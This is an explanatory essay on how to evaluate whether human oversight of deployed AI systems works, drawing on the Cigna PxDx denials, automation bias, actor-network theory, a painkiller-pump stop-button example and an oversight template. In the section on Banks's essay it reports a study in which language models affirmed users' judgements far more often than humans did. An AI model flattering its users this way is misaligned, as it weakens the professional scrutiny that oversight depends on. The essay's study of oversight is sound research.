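# Measuring whether human oversight of deployed AI systems works in practice

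## What human oversight is and what it would mean for it to work

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. The person given this work is the overseer. Hospitals, employers and transport operators appoint overseers, and lawmakers rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for high-risk systems. An intervention is anything the overseer does to the system or its outputs, such as correcting, stopping or escalating, and an override is an intervention that replaces or rejects a single output. An organisation can appoint an overseer without reducing the risk of harm.

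That seems to have happened at the American health insurer Cigna. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for each diagnosis, and turned down those that did not match. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. PxDx is a set of rules, far simpler than most of what is now called AI, but the doctors had the same role as anyone who signs off a machine's outputs.

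Cigna called this description "incorrect" and, according to Healthcare Dive, defended PxDx as a standard review much like those of other insurers. The dispute is still in court. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the main question is whether an algorithm can supply the individual review that California law requires. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

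The speed alone doesn't show that the rejections were wrong, and most of them may have followed Cigna's policy correctly. But a doctor who never opens the file can't notice the wrong ones, so patients had to challenge them by appealing. Cigna estimated that 5% would. One patient, himself a physician, appealed the rejection of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

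*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people, often working across distributed organisational structures, monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

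"Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned people to the role, trained them and given them a place in the organisation, so a customer who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer. "Distributed" means that several people may share the work. An operator might watch single outputs while a domain expert takes the borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over months. Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm, and having the output on a screen is not enough. Intervening includes correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision and sending the system back for retraining. It requires understanding when action is needed and having the control to take it. Cigna's doctors had an assignment and performed an action but, according to ProPublica's account, did not monitor.

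The "effective" part of the definition matters most for evaluating oversight, because it defines success by whether oversight reduces harm. Evaluators can't establish this by counting reviewers or signatures. A low number of accidents isn't enough either, unless they can estimate how many there would have been without the overseer.

### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues separate the work an AI system helps with (the task layer) from the work of watching over the system (the oversight layer). Their example is an AI tool that reads head CT scans for signs of acute bleeding.

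| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect bleeding and give a diagnosis | Correct the tool's diagnostic errors and fix faults in the workflow |
| Technology | The AI tool, which highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding | Software that records diagnoses for audit or flags possible misdiagnoses |
| People | Radiologists or emergency clinicians who review the tool's flags and decide on treatment | A senior radiologist who audits decisions; safety officers who watch for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time |
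| Organisation | Clinical protocols, hospital IT and rules for the tool's use | Time set aside for review, channels between front-line and senior radiologists, division of duties |

The layers describe roles, and one person can hold a role in each. A radiologist who reads scans with the tool is doing the task, and when she rejects a false alarm she is also overseeing the tool. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds the same overlap where AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with some autonomy, ask their own users for approval. One person's roles can conflict. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair scores. The manager cannot do both if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the system ranked lower.

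Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer again, by what the overseer can change. Real-time oversight changes a single case, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report before it does harm. Systemic oversight covers many cases together; for example, a designer notices drift and retrains the tool. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Sterz and colleagues define human oversight more narrowly, excluding performance monitoring and engineering decisions, although Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers. The broader definition seems more useful for evaluation, as long as the evaluator states which kind of oversight is being tested. The kind matters because a monthly audit may protect next month's patients but comes too late for a patient whose scan the tool misreads today.

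### Approving outputs and supervising a process

Much of the writing on oversight distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who supervises a running process and steps in when something looks wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review students' chats with an AI system, adopts a causal test from Baum and Laux. A person's role is constitutive if the process could produce no output without them, and corrective if the output would go out anyway but they can prevent or change it. Baum and Laux count only the corrective role as oversight proper, and an approver who passes everything as routine provides no oversight. The Cigna doctors' role was constitutive because the company needed their signatures to issue a rejection, but they corrected nothing by signing.

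*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) disagrees and ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, though also the slowest. It too expects approval to become rubber-stamping as volume rises, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. On-the-loop supervision keeps the process fast but depends on sustained attention, which fades. The work adds an over-the-loop position, in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. This scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the positions according to the stakes, with individual approval kept for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

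The timing of the check is a separate choice. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that distinguishes live oversight from later inspection. Reviewers can look at every output or at a sample, and they can do so always or only when an affected person asks, as with Cigna's appeals. The seminar's participants also held that training, interface design and organisational conditions enable oversight but are not themselves oversight. On that view, a company's training certificates do not prove that its oversight works.

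### What counts as effective

Oversight can reduce harm at three levels, which Gaube and colleagues describe as increasingly demanding. The first is handover, in which a human takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the second level, error detection, the overseer must recognise a bad output from a system that otherwise appears to be working and decide whether to override it. The third, synergy, also requires the overseer to accept good outputs, so that the human and AI together perform better than either would alone.

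The third level is harder because overseers also make mistakes. Suppose an AI tool gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong. An overseer who corrects 30 of those but wrongly overrides 40 correct readings leaves 60 errors, ten more than the tool made alone. An evaluator therefore needs both the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs caught) and the false intervention rate (the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden).

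Research on human-AI combinations gives little reason to assume that they do better than either the human or the AI alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, in which the combinations performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though they did gain where the AI did not outperform the humans. The comparison is severe, because a pair that does worse than its better member can still beat the AI if the human is the better member. But many organisations adopt an AI system because they expect it to outperform their experts, and where it does, the finding suggests that adding the human lowered performance. Even then, oversight might be worth having if the overseer loses a little accuracy on routine cases but prevents a rare disaster, a benefit that an average over all cases would hide.

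Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or if the workplace disregards their objections by default, which Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options". The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it, though the knowledge need not be perfect. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles on a shift so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks it, through no fault of their own. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the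 example of a racist overseer of a university admissions system who has all the power and knowledge the job requires but uses them to override the high rankings of applicants of colour.

Of these conditions, epistemic access is the one Cigna's arrangement most clearly fails to meet. The doctors saw no patient records, so a more prominent "reject this denial" button would have changed little. Their intentions are harder to judge from outside, but the company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Smaller features of a job can also influence overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let through outputs they would otherwise reject.

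On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an overseer who lacks the information or the power to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for it, whatever the job description says. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can still shift blame onto such overseers, and that the overseers' presence creates an illusion of control.

How much power or knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the term vague. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if they are effective enough for the context. The legal working group at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded that any such threshold needs a normative judgement, so it cannot be set by measurement alone. An overseer might also meet all four conditions without meeting the harm-based definition, for example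 by reducing no harm in a year when the system made no serious error. The conditions are probably most useful for diagnosing why oversight that should reduce harm does not.

### Why capable overseers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other information shows that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with a reliable system, since it is rational to pay attention to other things when the system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When the guidance later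 turned out to be wrong, that reliance had made them less able to detect even obvious errors. One countermeasure, having overseers judge the case before they see the AI's output, seems to partly reduce the effect, but users accept a system less readily when it forces them to think first.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and it takes time to build. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, observed that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and has to act on minimum information. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended shutting down automatically.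 That isn't possible for an aircraft in flight, and for failures that unfold within seconds she thought a reliable automatic response was the only solution.

Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments going back to Mackworth in 1950, claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit applies to monitoring where little happens. For a reviewer working through a steady queue of outputs, automation bias is probably the larger danger.

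Bainbridge argues that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, mainly monitoring and taking over in abnormal conditions. Yet manual skill deteriorates without use, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through practice and feedback. The operator tends to have to take over when something is already wrong, and then needs more skill than average. This casts some doubt on treating handover as the least demanding level of oversight, at least when the person has spent months only watching.

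Monitoring is also difficult because the company asks the operator to check a system that does the job better than the operator, which is why the company installed it. A person can't verify in real time the decisions of a computer that weighs more factors, faster and by more precise criteria. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is unclear how reliable that judgement is. The employer can't fill the post with someone unskilled either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), looking back on Bainbridge's paper, explains that such monitors would not know what they were looking at or for.

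Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and examples in process control and aviation, and she does not measure how often AI oversight fails. The same mechanism applies wherever an AI system takes away the practice that kept its overseers competent, and Gaube and colleagues list reduced practice and missing feedback among the ways expertise erodes. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She expected the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, to require the greatest investment in training.

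## Whether oversight is a fixed property or an ongoing practice

Regulators and buyers would like to know, by the day an organisation installs an AI system, whether human oversight of it will work. They can know this if oversight depends on the system's design alone, but not if overseers stay competent only through continued practice.

On the property view, whether a system can be overseen depends on how its makers built it, including whether the screen shows what an overseer needs to see and whether the stop control works. An inspector can check such features once, issue a certificate and come back only when the maker changes the design. Article 14(1) of the AI Act, which *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) quotes in full, comes close to this view. It requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with interface tools, so that people can oversee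 them effectively while they are in use.

The view has some merit. Bad design can rule oversight out, and no amount of training helps an overseer whose screen hides the relevant facts. A provider (in EU law, the body that develops a system and places it on the market) may also sell the same system to hundreds of deployers, the organisations that use it. It can't inspect all their workplaces, and it seems unfair to hold it responsible for things it doesn't control. But a system that people could oversee may still have nobody overseeing it, and Article 14 seems to cover more than design. Leiden University (2026), summarising a chapter by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, reports that she organises the Article's requirements around the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment in which they work. A provider can do a lot for comprehension, but a deployer such as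 a hospital controls parts of the working environment, including how many nurses work at night.

On the practice view, oversight exists only while people, tools, rotas and rules keep producing it. The same system can be overseen effectively on Monday afternoon but not on Monday night, so certifying the product is weak evidence that oversight works, and the evaluator has to study individual work shifts.

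Brey (2005) distinguishes three accounts of technological artefacts. Realists hold that artefacts have inherent properties, while social constructivists hold that artefacts have only the properties people attribute to them. Actor-network theory, which Brey calls a hybrid perspective, does not sharply divide the social from the technical. The property view of oversight is realist. The practice view doesn't have to be constructivist, since a broken stop button stays broken whatever the staff believe about it. Actor-network theory is probably the most useful way to develop the practice view in detail.

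### Actor-network theory and its terms

Actor-network theory explains an outcome by tracing the people, devices, documents and rules that jointly produce it. An actor is anything that affects the outcome, so an alarm or a rota can be one. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) asks researchers to describe the technical and social sides of a problem in a single vocabulary, a rule he calls generalised symmetry. He leaves open what causes nonhuman actors to behave as they do, so the rule doesn't imply that alarms have intentions.

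Callon studied a plan to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In the early 1970s, three researchers saw scallop larvae in Japan anchor themselves to collectors in the sea and grow there out of reach of predators. To repeat this in France, they needed French larvae to anchor, fishermen to spare the young scallops and other scientists to accept the results. Drawing such different parties into one project and speaking on their behalf is what Callon calls translation. He divides it into four moments, which can overlap. In problematisation, the researchers defined the problem so that everyone else needed their research to solve it. In interessement, they put devices between the parties and whatever might draw them away, such as nets between the larvae and the starfish. In enrolment, the parties took up their roles, after the researchers had tried out different depths and materials.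 In mobilisation, about a hundred larvae came to represent all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates came to represent all the fishermen.

The first trial succeeded, and larvae attached to the researchers' nets. In later years the nets stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve fishermen took the young scallops that the researchers had placed in a protected area. Callon concludes that translation is a process that may fail, and that such alliances hold only at a certain place and time. His account of mobilisation is also a warning for evaluators, who watch a few overseers on a few days and treat them as representative of every later shift, even though oversight that works during the test may fail afterwards.

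Designers make assumptions about who will use a thing and where, and build those assumptions into it. In a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), Madeleine Akrich calls these built-in assumptions a script. She studied a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, that a French government agency promoted for poorer countries. To keep people from damaging it, the designers chose nonstandard plugs and watertight batteries and left out a separate switch. But the wires had a fixed length, and markets outside the capital did not stock the right batteries or tubes. The contractor also forbade users to call a local electrician and offered to visit twice a year instead. Each choice made sense to the designers, whose clients were the donating agency and the receiving government. The users lost control of the installation and often found it hard to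 work the light.

Akrich had not thought about the plugs before she left Paris. She realized their importance only when she compared the user the designers had imagined with the people who had the kits. An oversight interface could go wrong in the same way if its designers have the buyer or the regulator in mind rather than the overseer.

Delegation means handing a task to another actor, human or not. In Bruno Latour's example, a building's owner can delegate closing a door to a porter or a mechanical door-closer. *Mixing Humans and Nonhumans Together* (Johnson, 1988), which Latour published under a pseudonym, describes the door-closer as a "highly moral, highly social actor". His *Where are the missing masses, sociology of a few mundane artefacts* quotes a handwritten notice on a Paris door one freezing February: "The groom is on strike, for God's sake, keep the door closed". The groom was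 the door-closer, and once it stopped working, everyone who used the door had to close it themselves.

People seldom examine an arrangement while it works, and they come to rely on it as a black box. Bijker and Law describe motorists who hardly noticed the Cypress Structure, a raised double-deck road in Oakland, California, until it collapsed in the earthquake of October 1989. Most people learned only then that the concrete pillars lacked spiral reinforcement, that engineers had worried about this, and that a shortage of money had delayed the repairs.

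In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour accepts "social" as a label for a bundle of ties that already holds together, but objects when researchers treat it as a kind of material that can explain things by itself. "Human oversight" can be misused in the same way. Saying that patients are safe because the ward has human oversight explains nothing until someone traces the ties that make up that oversight.

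### What a stop button depends on

Article 14 mentions a stop button as one way for an overseer to intervene. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set how fast pumps give patients a strong painkiller, and every pump has a stop button. The system misjudges a patient's needs and the pump starts to give too much. The patient will be harmed unless the drug's effect begins to fade within ten minutes.

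Pressing the button prevents the harm only if several other conditions are met. The bedside monitor, which is separate from the AI system, must detect the patient's slow breathing and sound its alarm early enough. A nurse must be close enough to hear it and free to respond, and must not dismiss it as another false alarm. She must recognise that the pump is the cause, and the ward's rules must let her stop it without waiting for a doctor. The button must work, the pump must stay off, and the drug already in the patient's body must wear off in time. Data & Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents*, the notice for an event in August 2026, makes a similar point about software: approval prompts and pause buttons work only when users can recognise a mistake and intervene.

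On the day shift, all of this holds, and the patient is safe with two minutes to spare. But the hospital could change one thing. It might assign one nurse to two wards at night, so that she needs four minutes to reach the patient instead of one. Or it might keep the day staffing, but the ward manager, tired of false alarms, might lower the monitor's threshold from ten breaths a minute to eight, so that the alarm sounds three minutes later.

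| Minutes after the overdose begins | Day shift | Night shift, one nurse for two wards | Day shift, lower alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Nurse reaches the patient | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Nurse presses the stop button | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Drug's effect begins to fade | 8 | 11 | 11 |

The AI system, the pump and the button are the same in every case, and the nurse does her job each time. After either change, she is a minute too late.

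The pump's designers assumed that a nurse would always be about a minute away. Actor-network theory calls this assumption a script, and the night rota departs from it. The hospital has delegated the watching to the monitor. When the alarm comes later, the nurses have to do some of that watching again, as with the Paris door, but nobody has put up a notice to tell them. Translation is the work of getting nurses who have other patients to put this alarm first, and every false alarm makes that harder. The hospital's safety file may reduce the whole arrangement to a black box, with the entry "stop button: yes".

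An advocate of the property view could answer that the provider should supply the monitor too and lock its threshold. That would prevent the manager's change, but it would also shut users out of their own equipment, as the designers Akrich describes did. It would not change the rota, because the provider does not employ the nurses.

A good safety engineer could draw up the same timeline without any sociology. Actor-network theory mainly adds a reason to keep the list of causes open. An evaluator who decides beforehand that oversight depends only on the person and the interface will probably leave out the rota, as Akrich at first left out the plugs.

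### Other relational accounts of oversight

In his master's thesis, *Re-assembling mobility for automated public transport*, Bornschlegl (2022) applied actor-network theory to a case of supervised automation. Two automated shuttle buses ran on a fixed route through Seestadt, a new district of Vienna, from June 2019 to June 2021, with human operators who took over when necessary. Bornschlegl interviewed one operator and a representative of each of four organisations, rode the buses many times and traced the equipment along the route on foot. He describes the trial as a network that its partners had to build by rearranging existing infrastructure, adding sensors and datasets, and adapting the vehicles to the district. One of his two main themes is how Seestadt was made into an ideal testing ground.

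If the partners did shape the district to suit the buses, then a good safety record there is partly due to the route, and a city that buys the same vehicle can't assume it will get the same record. Bornschlegl did not set out to measure how many errors the operators caught. The operators also did not work remotely, so his study bears only indirectly on remote control. Citing earlier work by Stayton and co-authors and by Tennant and Stilgoe, he disputes that such vehicles are autonomous at all, since the automation still depends on people.

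Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also holds that relations produce oversight, but she draws on relational sociology and organisation studies and focuses on relations between people. She relies on Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and financial trading arises from networks of interaction. If so, she argues, professionals' ability to oversee an AI system must also arise from their relations with one another, with the developers and with the people their decisions affect.

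An AI system can weaken these relations without a technical fault. A risk score that looks certain gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague, and people who ask less may also become less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did on average, and users preferred the models that did so. She wants professionals to maintain their working relationships, including those that involve conflict, and developers to study workplaces as well as consult individual experts.

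Banks's essay is an opinion piece in a blog-post symposium, *What It Means to Be Human in the Automated State* (Fink and Morozova, 2026). It gives a plausible mechanism by which consulting colleagues could help overseers catch more errors, but no evidence that it does. An evaluator could test this by comparing the detection rates of overseers who discuss doubtful cases with those of overseers who work alone. However, someone who followed only Banks's theory could easily overlook the alarm threshold, because it is not a relationship between people.

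Santuber and colleagues start from media theory, mainly the work of the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Yuk Hui, who describe people and technical objects as continually shaping each other. Their main objection to Article 14 is that what an overseer sees conveys little of what the system is doing. A computer-vision system works with what media theorists call operational images, strings of values that only other machines can read, and the picture on the overseer's screen is a separate product made for human eyes. In earlier work, they had argued that oversight is impossible from a technical perspective.

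They also object to the stop button because it reduces oversight to one operator with a yes-or-no choice. They argue that nobody can stop a networked system by shutting down hardware or filing a single emergency report, and that this arrangement lets everyone who developed the system avoid accountability. They want oversight to become a form of contestation, in which people together dispute what the system does. To dramatise their argument, they built an installation for a 2025 festival in Linz, with 34 red buttons and 33 screen modules showing military, police and surveillance footage. The buttons triggered different commands in a random arrangement, visitors got no manual, and no button stopped the system from harming society.

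The installation can't count as evidence about real control rooms, since its makers designed the confusion into it. The claim that oversight is impossible seems too strong. A radiologist can see from the scan that a tool has misread it without knowing how the tool reached its answer, and Santuber and colleagues acknowledge findings that people have caught automated systems' mistakes. Their worry has more force when the overseer has only the system's output to judge by. Contestation would be a useful addition to oversight, because the people affected by a decision often know things the overseer doesn't. But Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal, and a patient with ten minutes left has no time to contest a decision.

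### Pass marks and responsibility

A regulator who commissions an actor-network study may get a detailed description but no verdict on whether the oversight works. Callon's method includes no standard for deciding how many missed overdoses are too many. He makes it a principle not to judge the positions of the people he studies, and he calls his own account no more and no less valid than any other.

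But the pass mark has to come from somewhere else anyway. In the pump example, the ten-minute limit comes from the drug and the patient, and how many failures a hospital may accept is a value judgement. The evaluator traces the network to find out what to time. Callon could also stay neutral and still report a failure, because the empty nets were a failure by the researchers' own standard. This reply works less well where an organisation's own standard is only that somebody signs each file, because the evaluator then has to bring in an outside standard, such as the reduction of harm.

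The other common objection is that the theory blurs responsibility. If the rota, the alarm and the nurse are all actors, a manager can blame the network rather than any particular person. Callon invites this objection when he writes that scallops, fishermen and scientists were all equally important.

Akrich's chapter contains the best reply. When designers decide what to delegate to whom, they create what she calls a "geography of responsibilities", which tracing a network can reveal. In the hospital, tracing leads to the manager who lowered the threshold and to whoever approved the night rota, while a report limited to the bedside would probably have blamed the nurse. But it is hard to know where to stop tracing. Bijker and Law follow the causes of the Cypress collapse from the pillars to the budget and on to electoral priorities and attitudes to taxation, which involve most of California's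 voters.

Actor-network theory has no rule for deciding who is responsible, but the conditions for moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues set out provide one. No alarm or rota can meet those conditions, and a nurse who was four minutes away did not have the power to prevent the harm. The manager did have that power, and he is responsible if he knew enough about what a later alarm would do. The objection therefore succeeds against using generalised symmetry to assign blame, but not against using it to look for causes.

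### Oversight as a capacity under stated conditions

Most wards keep much the same equipment, staff and rules from one week to the next, so the strict practice view, which makes every test result obsolete at the end of the shift, seems exaggerated. No regulator could work with it either. A middle position treats oversight as the capacity of the system, the overseers, their tools, the staffing and the rules to together catch a certain share of errors in time, under conditions that the evaluator states. Engineers rate bridges in much the same way. Watching the Cypress Structure carry its daily traffic could not have shown anyone that it lacked the capacity to withstand the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake.

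Sterz and colleagues come close to this position. Their four conditions describe the overseer, but the researchers also consider how technical design, individual factors and the surroundings help or hinder that person. In their examples, a factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

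For the pumps, such a claim might be that nurses stop 95% of overdoses within the time limit, provided that each ward has its own nurse and the alarm sounds at ten breaths a minute. Anyone can check whether a given shift meets those conditions. The night shift doesn't, so the hospital has no evidence that its nights are either safe or unsafe. They may still be safe, for example if the nurse on duty is unusually quick or the two wards share a corridor.

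The weak point of the middle position is its list of conditions, because evaluators can list only the conditions they have thought of. Akrich, for example, would not have listed the plugs before she left Paris for the field. It therefore makes sense to trace the arrangement in the field before testing it, and to treat the first list as provisional.

An inspector who held the property view would test the pump's display and stop button before sale and again after every design change. An evaluator who held the practice view would watch nurses at work, including at night, and would never treat the findings of a visit as final. An evaluator who held the capacity view would measure how many overdoses the nurses stop in time under the least favourable conditions that the hospital allows. The hospital would then keep checking those conditions and repeat the test whenever one of them left the tested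 range. Checking rotas and alarm settings would take much less work than repeating the test, because the hospital probably records them anyway. Some conditions leave no record, such as how far the nurses still trust the alarm or whether they still ask one another for advice, so the hospital would also have to repeat the test from time to time even when no recorded condition had changed.

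## Finding out how the oversight is actually done

Before testing oversight under stated conditions, an evaluator has to find out what those conditions are. The written policy is a starting point, but it describes what people should do. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes tutors on a university statistics course whose job was to read students' chats with an AI learning assistant and write feedback on its behaviour. Judging by the job description, the tutors could correct the assistant, but their feedback changed it only once in three months, and most of them could not tell whether their work had any effect.

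### From the written policy to the working arrangement

The description takes five steps.

1. Name the harms that the oversight should prevent and the people who would suffer them. "Errors" is too vague, because an overseer who looks for unfairly low exam marks will probably overlook the unfairly high ones.
2. List everyone who monitors the system or can intervene in it, whether or not the policy mentions them. The list might include a colleague whom overseers ask for advice, or the person who writes an AI agent's instructions.
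3. Record what each person sees, what they may do and how much time they have, along with the devices and rules they rely on (a habit that actor-network theory encourages).
4. Follow several real decisions from the system's output to its consequence. Some should be cases in which the overseer did nothing, because any missed errors will be among them.
5. Compare the result with the written procedure and note every difference.

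Gaube and colleagues offer useful questions for the third step. On monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information reaches the overseer in time, and whether the overseer can notice it and interprets it correctly. On intervening, they ask whether the overseer is able to act, which takes permission, skill and willingness, and whether any suitable intervention is feasible, given its effort, cost and delay.

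Time is the easiest of these to check. The average time per output is the hours on the rota divided by the number of outputs. An average as low as Cigna's 1.2 seconds would be strong evidence, before any fieldwork, that reviewers weren't examining each output closely.

Practice can differ from procedure without being at fault. The tutors were passing anonymised chats to one another through private channels before their software had a sharing feature. If this gave them second opinions on difficult chats, it was a useful part of the oversight that wasn't in any procedure. It might also have been a privacy problem, or just a way to share funny chats. The evaluator should record a difference like this before judging it.

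### A template for the description

Gaube and colleagues have created a template for recording how oversight is done. It describes the task layer and the oversight layer under matching headings, then sets out the oversight process as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Users fill in the oversight parts separately for real-time oversight (single cases), systemic oversight (many cases together) and compliance oversight (legal and contractual duties).

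One of their four worked examples is a system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. A transcription module turns each applicant's answers into text. An evaluation module, which learned from 1,000 earlier applicants, then scores the applicant's fit from 0 to 100%, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. The main harm is that suitable people get low scores. This is most likely when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language is not English, because the transcription module then makes more mistakes. In condensed form, the oversight part of the template looks like this:

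| | Real-time layer | Systemic layer | Compliance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officers |
| Monitor | Transcription errors, sound quality and accent for each applicant | Benchmarks over time, including shifts in scores between groups of applicants | Problems that the other layers report |
| Assess risk | Is the score adequate for this applicant? | Does the system work properly for every group? | Is the reported problem one of fairness? |
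| Decide | By training, duties and discretion | By training, duties and discretion | By training, duties and discretion |
| Intervene | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently | Warn the other layers; stop the evaluation module | Warn the other layers; stop the evaluation module; suggest solutions |
| Time available | No figure, though "limited time" appears among the risks | No figure | No figure |

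Filling in the template can expose weaknesses before anyone visits the workplace. Gaube and colleagues report that in this case it revealed a risk of diffuse responsibility between two designated overseers, where each might leave a problem to the other. They don't say which two, but the technician and the compliance officers are likely candidates, since both can stop the evaluation module and neither has a fixed threshold for doing so. The compliance officers also rely on reports from the other layers, so they never learn of a problem that nobody reports. The hiring manager is supposed to check each score but is also responsible for finishing quickly.

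The evaluator would then follow some actual applicants. Suppose a woman with a strong French accent records her answers in a noisy room and gets a score of 41%. The evaluator would compare her recording with the transcript, find out whether a warning about the sound appeared on the manager's screen, and ask whether the manager opened the recording before rejecting her. The evaluator would also ask whether the technician heard about the case. If the manager sorted the applicants by score and never scrolled down to 41%, nobody carried out the check that the procedure requires for every applicant.

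The layers also work at different speeds. In another worked example, an insulin pump adjusts its own dose for a person with diabetes. The patient oversees the pump in real time, checking the glucose readings several times an hour, while clinicians routinely review the accumulated data every quarter. If the pump's settings regularly leave the patient with high blood sugar after meals, the patient can correct each episode, but the settings may stay wrong for up to three months unless somebody reports the pattern. An evaluator who looked at only one layer would overrate or underrate the oversight.

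Gaube and colleagues tell users of the template to choose the layers relevant to their role, concentrate on those they are responsible for, and treat the listed points as examples. These instructions suit a team documenting its own work, but they are too loose for an evaluator, who needs all the layers filled in to see that compliance officers depend on other people's reports. A layer left blank can also mislead an evaluator. The insulin example has no compliance layer, although medical regulators supervise such devices closely.

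A completed template can also simply restate the policy. Co-authors with expertise in each field filled in the worked examples, which describe plausible arrangements rather than observations from a particular workplace. It therefore seems best to fill in the template twice, first from the documents and then from fieldwork. The differences between the two versions are the result of the fifth step.

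### What observation, interviews and action research reveal

Observation shows what overseers do, including things they would not think to mention. A researcher who sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings noticed that they brought up the oversight task less often as the semester went on. A single interview would not have revealed this, and the tutors may not have been aware of it. But observation alone cannot explain whether they lost interest, the task became routine, or something else changed.

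Interviews and group discussions are better at revealing reasons. They also cover events that the evaluator didn't witness, such as people sharing chats privately. Dhanorkar and co-authors interviewed software developers to study how they oversee coding agents. But people may describe the official procedure, or what they remember of it, rather than what they do, so it helps to ask about a specific recent case with its record at hand.

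In action research, researchers work with people in a workplace to identify a problem, change something and study what happens. This can reveal obstacles that nobody noticed while the arrangement stayed the same. It also changes the oversight being studied, so the evaluator should finish describing the existing arrangement first.

### Overseers who did the AI system's job again

The tutor study grew out of four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The 12 participants had experience of marking student work in computer science or psychology. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to check an AI system's marks, and gave them a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Afterwards, participants discussed how they had checked the answers and, in a second session,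 designed paper versions of a better interface.

Most of them began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. All four groups later concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not have checked everything. One participant knew the job was to oversee the system but fell back on old marking habits because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam. Some of the designs tried to prevent this, for example by leaving out a button for accepting each mark.

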